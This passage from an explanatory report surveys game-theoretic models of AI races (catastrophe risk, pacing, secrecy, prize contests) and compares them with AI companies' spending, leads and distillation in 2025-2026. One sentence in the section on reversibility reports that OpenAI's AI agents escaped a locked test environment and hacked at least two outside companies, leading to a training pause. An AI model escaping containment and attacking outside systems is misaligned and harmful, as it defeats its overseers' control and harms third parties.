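which rises with D. The next table assumes that the follower gets nothing, the chance of success is 0.5 and deploying costs 1.

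| Cost of a catastrophe to each state | Leading beats following above V = | The leader gains above V = | The two states together gain above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 2,002 |

When a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, a state would rather lead than follow at any value between 2 and 102, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region without raising its lower end, and Tan concludes that greater danger does not deter the race.

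### What happens if nobody deploys

Comparing leading with following makes sense only if the rival is going to deploy. If neither state deploys, there is no catastrophe and both get zero. Suppose V is 50 and D is 100, so that leading is worth −26 and following is worth −50. If both states try to deploy at the same moment and a coin toss decides which one leads, each has an expected payoff of −38.

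| A state's payoff | Rival deploys | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys | −38 | −26 |
| It holds back | −50 | 0 |

Each state does best by matching its rival, deploying if the rival is about to deploy and holding back if it holds back. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both states prefer the one in which nobody deploys. A state should deploy only if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 68 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, it would need to be 98 percent sure. In this game, greater danger therefore discourages deployment, because it raises how certain a state must be that its rival will deploy.

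Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a more destructive war does deter a first strike. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only above 102. Tan reaches opposite conclusions about the two cases by assuming that a country that holds its fire survives, because its enemy holds fire too, whereas a state that does not deploy AGI faces a rival that does. Tan states this premise openly, treating the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

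The thresholds also leave out what the states could gain by waiting, because they compare payoffs at a single moment. In Tan's model, safety research raises the chance of success over time, but Tan does not value the option to wait, leaving that to later work. Its value could be large. At V = 50, deploying with a success probability of 0.5 gives the two states a combined expected loss of 76. If both waited until the probability was 0.9, deploying would give them a combined expected gain of 24, before discounting.

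The catastrophe no longer cancels out if a state believes it is safer than its rival. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, because it prevents a more dangerous deployment. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. If D is 100, a state that gives itself a 50 percent chance and its rival 49 percent would deploy even a system worth nothing. A worse catastrophe makes such a state hurry more, and both states can believe they are the safer one. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Like the cancellation effect, the premium applies only if the rival would otherwise deploy.

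Tan also expects that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. This holds if states still expect each other to deploy. But a disaster that led each state to expect the other to hold back could move them to the better equilibrium without changing any payoffs.

### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

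When V is above 102, a state gains by deploying even if its rival would have waited. At V = 150, the leader gains 24 and the follower loses 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by deploying, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither deployed. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 200 instead of 100, the leader would gain only if V were above 202, and at V = 150 both states could wait.

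Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same change in a simpler game. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. They have equal chances if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents the added danger. Accelerating is best whatever the other country does if

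(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth nothing and x is 0.25.

| A country's expected payoff | Danger costs 20 | Danger costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 50 | 50 |
| It alone accelerates | 55 | 35 |
| Both accelerate | 30 | 10 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 5 | −15 |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 20, each country gains by breaking away from the baseline, so both accelerate. At 40, a country no longer gains by breaking away, so keeping to the baseline becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. A country whose rival accelerates gains 25 by doing the same, however large the loss, because it suffers that loss either way. Tan's cancellation effect therefore also occurs in this game, but only for a country that expects its rival to race.

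Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and accelerating reduces those returns. In the first column, if AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, neither country abandons restraint if doing so would lower its return by more than 5 a round, while a loss of 0.6 is enough if the chance is 10 percent.

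Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race between states as a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the reasons for racing, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make the race dangerous enough to justify cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the geopolitical race and finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. Even if both arguments are right, rivals may not come to trust each other.

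### How far a race goes when rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how rivals could stop without an agreement. In its model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot resume. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can end all profits forever. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from their technology.

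By advancing a little further, a firm raises all its future profits by some percentage but also risks losing them all. It should stop when the hazard rate reaches the rate at which its profits would grow. That growth rate depends on where its rival is, which gives two limits on the race:

- The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm gets at least this far.
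- The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and had just stopped. No equilibrium goes beyond it.

The ceiling holds because each firm can see the other stop. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has stopped would want to stop at once. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will too, and it prefers both stopping to continuing the race. Below the ceiling, if one firm stops, its rival still has a reason to continue and pull ahead.

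One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a contest for market share. The prize a firm competes for grows with its technology at a rate of b = 0.3. A contest weight determines how much a lead affects its share. At a weight of zero, the firms always get half each, and at a weight of 1, a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent. If the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of b plus half the weight. The hazard rate is λ₀ × e^(κt), where t is the level of technology, λ₀ is the hazard at the start and κ is 0.4. At the ceiling, the hazard equals the growth in profit, so

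t = ln((b + weight/2)/λ₀)/κ

The next table also gives the chance that disaster strikes before the technology gets that far.

| Contest weight | Hazard at the start, λ₀ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 37% | 63% |

In the second row, half the weight is what a firm would gain by taking market share from a rival that stood still. But the rival is advancing too, so neither gains share. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would choose a level of 1.0, the same as without rivalry.

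For the values in that row and a discount rate of 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the ceiling. Each firm is worth 31 percent less at the start than if both had committed to stop at 1.0, and 27 percent less than if neither had ever started. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar outcome in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

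The last row shows that greater danger does shorten Fudenberg and Koh's race. Doubling the initial hazard halves the ceiling and lowers the overall chance of disaster. If the hazard started at 0.8 or more, neither firm would advance.

### When a firm learns too late that its rival has stopped

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm learns this only after a random delay. The firm that stops first then falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still making progress.

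In the main example for this case, a firm's profit grows by 50 percent a year as it advances and shrinks by 25 percent a year as its rival advances. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard rate is constant at 1, so a disaster comes on average after one year of racing. With instant news, both firms would stop immediately. The outcomes are worth the following multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

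| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

If the average delay is more than 15 years, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped could not expect its rival to find out in time. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop. The threshold is long for a race that lasts one year on average because stopping together is worth so much that even a small chance of the rival noticing makes it worthwhile to stop first. A lower hazard makes the race easier to sustain. At a rate of 0.6, an average delay of 7 years would be enough.

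With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so they enter a war of attrition beyond the ceiling. This war is short if news travels fast, because the firm that stops second gains only a brief lead, while both firms risk everything by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under fairly general conditions, the expected distance the firms go beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the average delay in news.

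### When a rival might never stop

Distrust between firms does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does, and that an ordinary firm does not know which type it faces.

Two ordinary firms can stop in two ways. Both can stop at the start, each expecting the other to do the same, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because an ordinary rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm that was supposed to stop at the start a reason to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The firm's own progress prolongs the danger while it waits, so waiting adds a lot of risk if proof comes slowly but little if it comes quickly. When proof comes quickly, both firms therefore wait for it and neither stops.

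More transparency can therefore hurt before it helps. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is ordinary.

| Average time until a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What two ordinary firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | They may both stop at the start or both race until disaster |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | They always race until disaster |
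| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so they may avoid disaster |

Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh can only show that the chance of two such firms racing until disaster is at most 30 percent. This limit falls quickly as trust rises. In the middle row, disaster is certain even though both firms would stop if they knew what the other was like. An 8 percent chance can matter this much only because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

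### When the danger outlasts the race

So far, the danger has ended when both firms stop. A company that stops developing may nevertheless have built a system that stays dangerous for as long as people use it. Fudenberg and Koh consider this case briefly in their conclusion. Stopping no longer removes the existing hazard and only prevents it from growing. A firm then compares the growth in its profit with

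λ′/(r + λ)

where λ is the hazard rate, λ′ is how fast it rises as the technology advances and r is the discount rate. A high but steady hazard gives a firm no reason to stop.

Adding the same amount of hazard at every level now prolongs the race, because firms with less of a future to protect lose less by taking further risks. In the contest without rivalry, for example, the firms would still stop at 1.0 if the hazard were permanent, but a further background hazard of 0.1 a year would make them continue to 2.7. With a contest weight of 1, the race would have no ceiling.

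### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that choose between deploying a technology now and waiting to learn more. A state can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The more capable version gives it a better chance of winning the race but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, provided its rival has not ended the race first. Losing the race harms a state less than a disaster would, and Stafford and colleagues define the enmity between the states as the harm from losing divided by the harm from a disaster.

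In one example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts with a lead. The states' choices depend on how often the strongest version causes a disaster when a state deploys it.

| Chance of disaster per attempt | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Strongest version | Strongest version | Strongest version |
| About 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Strongest version |
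| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version |

As the technology becomes more dangerous, the overall chance that the race ends in disaster rises while the states keep taking the same gamble at worse odds, then drops at each threshold where they become more cautious. A safety improvement that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would make it less likely again, because the states would already be using the strongest version at every stage.

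Higher enmity never makes the race safer. When enmity is 0.6, the technology has to be more dangerous before the states hold back. A state that is behind can then be a particular threat if its technology has a reasonable chance of winning, because it may take a risk that it would avoid if it caught up. If it is too far behind to have that chance, it waits.

These results describe the safest equilibrium that Stafford and colleagues find for each set of values. In the middle range of danger, more reckless equilibria often exist too, because each state holds back only if it expects the other to. The results therefore show how much caution danger can produce if rivals coordinate well.

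### Why the models disagree about danger

In all the models, a shared catastrophe gives a player no reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to go ahead anyway. The models differ on whether a player should expect its rival to go ahead, and on whether restraint makes the world safe again.

| Model | What a player expects of its rival | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | It will deploy | None, or faster deployment by a state that thinks itself safer |
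| Abraham and colleagues | It may hold back or race | Holding back together can become an equilibrium, but racing remains one |
| Stafford and colleagues | It will behave as safely as any equilibrium allows | States become more cautious at certain thresholds |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with visible stops | It will stop if it sees the other stop at the ceiling | The race ends sooner |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with lasting danger | The same | The race can go further |

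Fudenberg and Koh give the best reason to expect restraint, because their firms stop out of self-interest and do not need to agree on an equilibrium beforehand. But they assume that stopping is permanent. If a firm could resume, its rival could not treat a stop as proof that the race was over. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling would then no longer hold, although the threat of resuming could also persuade firms to stop well before reaching it.

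## How fast developers go when they can slow down and resume

In most of the models so far, a firm makes one key decision, to invest, deploy or stop, and cannot reverse it. An AI developer can instead slow down for a year, see what its rivals do and speed up again. This makes a rival's restraint harder to trust, but a developer also loses less by trying restraint, because it can resume if nobody follows.

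Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down and resume, unlike the firms in their *Racing to Ruin*.

### Keeping pace with safety

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike, at a hazard rate that depends on how far that firm is above the threshold. After a pause, existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

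A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

A firm's profit therefore rises at a rate of α with its own progress and falls at a rate of β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the threshold advance at speed g and run no risk. If one firm is ahead, the other goes at full speed, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let the other firm catch up. Firms that are level but above the threshold pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that waiting would do them more harm than good. In that case they race even under the pacing strategy.

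### When firms race and when they pace

If both firms slow down from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps taking customers as fast as before. These two losses are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result.

They compare the cutoffs with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as the actual race, in which the hazard may keep rising.

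| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 30 years, the discount rate is 10 percent a year and the cutoffs are 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. The hazard rises by 0.71 percentage points for every year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 3 percent a year. This is between the cutoffs, so both strategies are equilibria.

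When both firms start at the threshold, each is worth 12.0 times its current yearly profit if both pace and 10.3 times if both race. If both race, there is about an even chance of disaster within 20 years. Each firm would therefore prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Now suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival is three years of full-speed progress behind.

| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Value to the leader |
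|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Never draws level | 10.3 |
| Paces | Paces | 11.1 |
| Paces until the rival draws level, then races | Races | 10.2 |

Slowing down helps the leader only if its rival also slows down after catching up. If the rival doesn't, the leader loses little, because it can speed up again. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival reciprocating is above about one in six.

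Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that will never slow down, because the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up. Below the lower cutoff, either firm would gain by switching from pacing to racing, even if its rival responded by racing too.

### Why faster safety research may not be enough

Faster safety research favors pacing because firms give up less growth when they stay at the threshold. But it also makes racing safer, because the firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, on balance, faster safety research can only make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain.

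That does not always eliminate the race. With the example's other values, racing is an equilibrium as long as each year of progress beyond the threshold adds less than 0.83 percentage points to the yearly hazard. This limit falls toward 0.44 points as the speed of safety research approaches the firms' top speed. If each year of progress added 0.4 points, racing would therefore remain an equilibrium at any speed of safety research below the firms' top speed.

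This result depends on the hazard growing in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If the hazard instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the firms cross the threshold, fast enough safety research does rule out racing, because both cutoffs shrink toward zero while the hazard stays the same.

A lower discount rate also favors pacing if the hazard grows with distance, since the worst danger in a race comes late.

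### When the best models are secret

AI companies usually have internal models that they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a model becomes public, earns money and creates risk. A firm can then stop pacing and race unseen until the lag has passed. Once its rival finds out, it races too but cannot catch up.

The next table applies their formula to the same two firms, with a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

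| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1 year |
| 2% | 2.6 years |
| 2.5% | 8 years |
| 3% | 18 years |
| 3.3% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Racing is an equilibrium for every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator. They assume that a model is harmless until its release, so their analysis leaves out any danger from systems that a company uses only internally.

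### Three labs competing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing AI labs might go than labs that follow a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

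A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them would have earned. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a month before its rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 percent.

A month's lead is worth 2.5 percent of what the lab expects to earn, and receiving those earnings a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent. The lab weighs this 2.75 percent against only a third of the industry-wide benefit of slower research, because it controls only one of the three sources of danger. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay at all three labs would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the labs all arrive together and none gains a lead, so a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to justify waiting.

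| What makes labs hurry | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and ignoring the danger to others | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Only ignoring the danger to others | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

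The top row is an input, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a research share of 50 percent, and the other rows are results. Labs that use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for research still finish in 69 months, because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, which makes it grow almost 3,000-fold in that time. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

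How much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If labs first start counting all the danger that their own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

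The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will give up a given private advantage, such as a better chance at the prize, only for three times as large a reduction in hazard. Neither cause alone would produce anything like the full race.

When safety research improves, the racing labs in Gan's model raise their research share, which offsets part of the safety gain. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise that share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. These labs face some danger at any speed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by keeping pace with safety. Faster safety research therefore lets those firms stay safe while giving up less speed.

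Requiring every lab to devote more computing power to safety has a similar limitation. If each had to devote 25 percent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on research, it would be 4.1 percent.

### More labs, and more resources for each

In Gan's model, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 and then 81 percent. These figures assume that each lab's share of the danger shrinks as others join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the percentage of computing power devoted to capability research can fall as labs are added, but the total danger still rises in the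 cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms makes it faster and more dangerous. The firms in their model draw on a fixed pool of resources, and competition leads them to shift more of it from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also leave more room for safety, which reduces the danger. Above the critical market size, where reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, extra resources increase the danger instead. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, recommends combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

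### One lab's restraint

Suppose only one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent. Its rivals cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three followed the rule. The restrained lab would gain by speeding up again, so Gan does not expect a voluntary pledge to last.

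When one lab slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. If one of three equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main case, it is worth exactly three times as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and find that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer pace.

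In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so it cannot make its restraint depend on what the others do. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down, watch its rival, and resume if the rival does not reciprocate. Gan's result therefore shows the weakness of an unconditional pledge, but we can infer little from it about an offer to slow down for as long as others do.

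### Publishing every finding at once

If each lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the common rule's pace even without a limit on speed. They would share a single frontier, so none could get ahead. Extra research by one lab would move all three forward, causing a third of the acceleration and a third of the added danger that would result if all three did the same. Each lab would therefore face the same trade-off as the whole industry.

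This goes much further than letting rivals see how capable a model is, which is all that Fudenberg and Koh's firms need. Gan also assumes that research has no direct cost and affects a lab only through timing and danger. If research did have a direct cost, each lab would have a reason to let the others do it, as in the war of attrition over a free license. Gan lists other ways in which real publication would fall short: releases come late, labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

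### Where the numbers come from

Gan took four inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for regulation: the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the 40 percent chance under strict safety rules, and the number of companies. The AI Futures Project offered these figures "for the sake of example" rather than estimating them from data, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. The 50 percent research share, the size of the prize and the growth of computing power are assumptions too.

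The contest's apparent importance depends largely on its strength, which is chosen to match an assumed racing speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when it is removed second. A common rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose a 50 percent research share. The danger is then packed into less time, so finishing early avoids more exposure and a month's delay does less good. Gan cites forecasts by the AI Futures Project whose medians run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range. With the contest as strong as in the main case, labs race at the maximum research share when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

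The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Discounting and the labs' disregard for the danger to others then push research above 50 percent, even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates are not limited to a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous.

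## How well competition among AI developers fits the models

Gan's figures are assumptions, but we can compare many of the conditions the models require with what AI companies did in 2025 and 2026. The fit depends on the decision, because building a data center, releasing a finished AI model and starting work on a far more capable one differ in what a company can undo, what its rivals can see and what it gains by going first.

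### How much of the money is sunk

Waiting has option value only if an investment is hard to reverse. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Much of it goes into chips and data centers for AI. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Google has also committed to $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

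A company that builds too early loses only part of this. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years. Suppose a company spends $100 billion in these proportions, and the demand it expected arrives two years late. If both the equipment and the data centers lose value evenly, and the data centers last 20 years, the company wastes about $25 billion, plus interest. It wastes less if it finds other uses for the capacity, and more if better chips make the ones it bought obsolete.

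For now, a company with spare capacity can rent it out. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But if demand for AI fell everywhere, all the companies would have spare capacity at once. Pindyck's steel plant likewise loses its resale value when the whole industry is weak.

Developers also pass some of the risk of investing early to their suppliers, which makes early investment less dangerous for them. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing one expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip company Broadcom would support much of the roughly $35 billion that pays for Google-designed chips. Google offers similar support for loans on the data centers.

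Research is easier to stop than construction. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can slow down and resume fits this pause better than their model of permanent stopping.

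A company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Whether a lead lasts

Firms race only if leading is more profitable than following, and a short lead may add little. In the running example, having the market to itself for six months before a rival permanently caught up would add less than 1 percent to the value of a firm's project. A lead matters more if it brings customers who stay or helps the leader make its next advance sooner.

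So far, leads among AI developers have often been short. Anthropic had no revenue at the start of 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT had already taken off. According to The Decoder, Anthropic earned $100 million that year, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. In a World Economic Forum transcript of a discussion at Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, recalled that a year earlier many people had thought Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was lagging behind OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said it was back near the top of the rankings.

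These reversals do not show that being late is harmless. Google already had a large research organization and a business that could pay for catching up. Anthropic's growth also reflects how fast the whole market was expanding, which left room for new companies to grow without taking customers from old ones.

Leads could last longer if AI systems do more of the research on their successors, because a company with a better private model could then improve faster than its rivals and widen the gap. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. But writing code is only part of the work. At Davos, Amodei said that AI cannot speed up some things, such as chip manufacturing and model training. Hassabis said it was still unknown whether AI could run the whole cycle of improvement without people.

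A first-mover advantage that is small today could become large at some higher level of AI capability. Developers who believe this have a reason to hurry now, even if no past lead has lasted.

### What a follower can copy

The models' result changes when the second firm can cheaply use the first firm's work. The best-known way AI developers do this is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use in China.

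In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This method, called distillation, was cheap, but it started from a large model that Alibaba had already built. AsiaOne notes that distillation can transfer selected skills to smaller systems, but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

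The quality of the copy matters a great deal in the running example. When the second entrant's product was as good as the first firm's, a 12 percent saving on its entry cost was enough to end the race. A worse copy earns less and takes less revenue from the leader. The next table gives the smallest saving at which the first firm can wait for its best moment to invest.

| Leader's revenue once the copy is on sale | Copier's revenue | Saving that ends the race |
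|---|---|---|
| 0.5Y | 0.5Y | 12% |
| 0.6Y | 0.4Y | 59% |
| 0.65Y | 0.3Y | 95% |

Cheap imitation turns a race into a waiting game only if the copies are good. If they are poor, a developer can still do better by leading than by following, even when copying costs almost nothing.

The quality of the copies is disputed. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

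The same official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their version, because the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one credits the developers' own work.

American developers also imitate Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models with downloadable weights.

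### Who is racing, and what they can see

Many of the models have two identical firms, and Gan's has three, but at least five American companies compete at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). This was an executive's estimate, not a measurement, and any American company that wants fewer rules or tighter limits on chip sales can use a small gap to support its case.

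In the patent race of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm that falls behind gives up unless it has some way to overtake the leader. Meta fell behind but kept building. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called its Llama 4 model a "disappointment", yet during 2026 the company raised the low end of its planned capital spending for the year from $115 billion to $135 billion. Either Meta expects to overtake the leaders or it thinks a lower place is still worth having. Either belief would be a reason to doubt that one early winner will take everything.

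The companies also differ in how much they gain from a rival's success. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with chips, so Google gains when Anthropic grows. In the investment models, a firm that shares in its rival's success has less reason to race.

Rivals can see each other's spending quite well, because the largest companies publish it every quarter and announce plans for the coming year. Since a data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, competitors often have time to respond before it opens.

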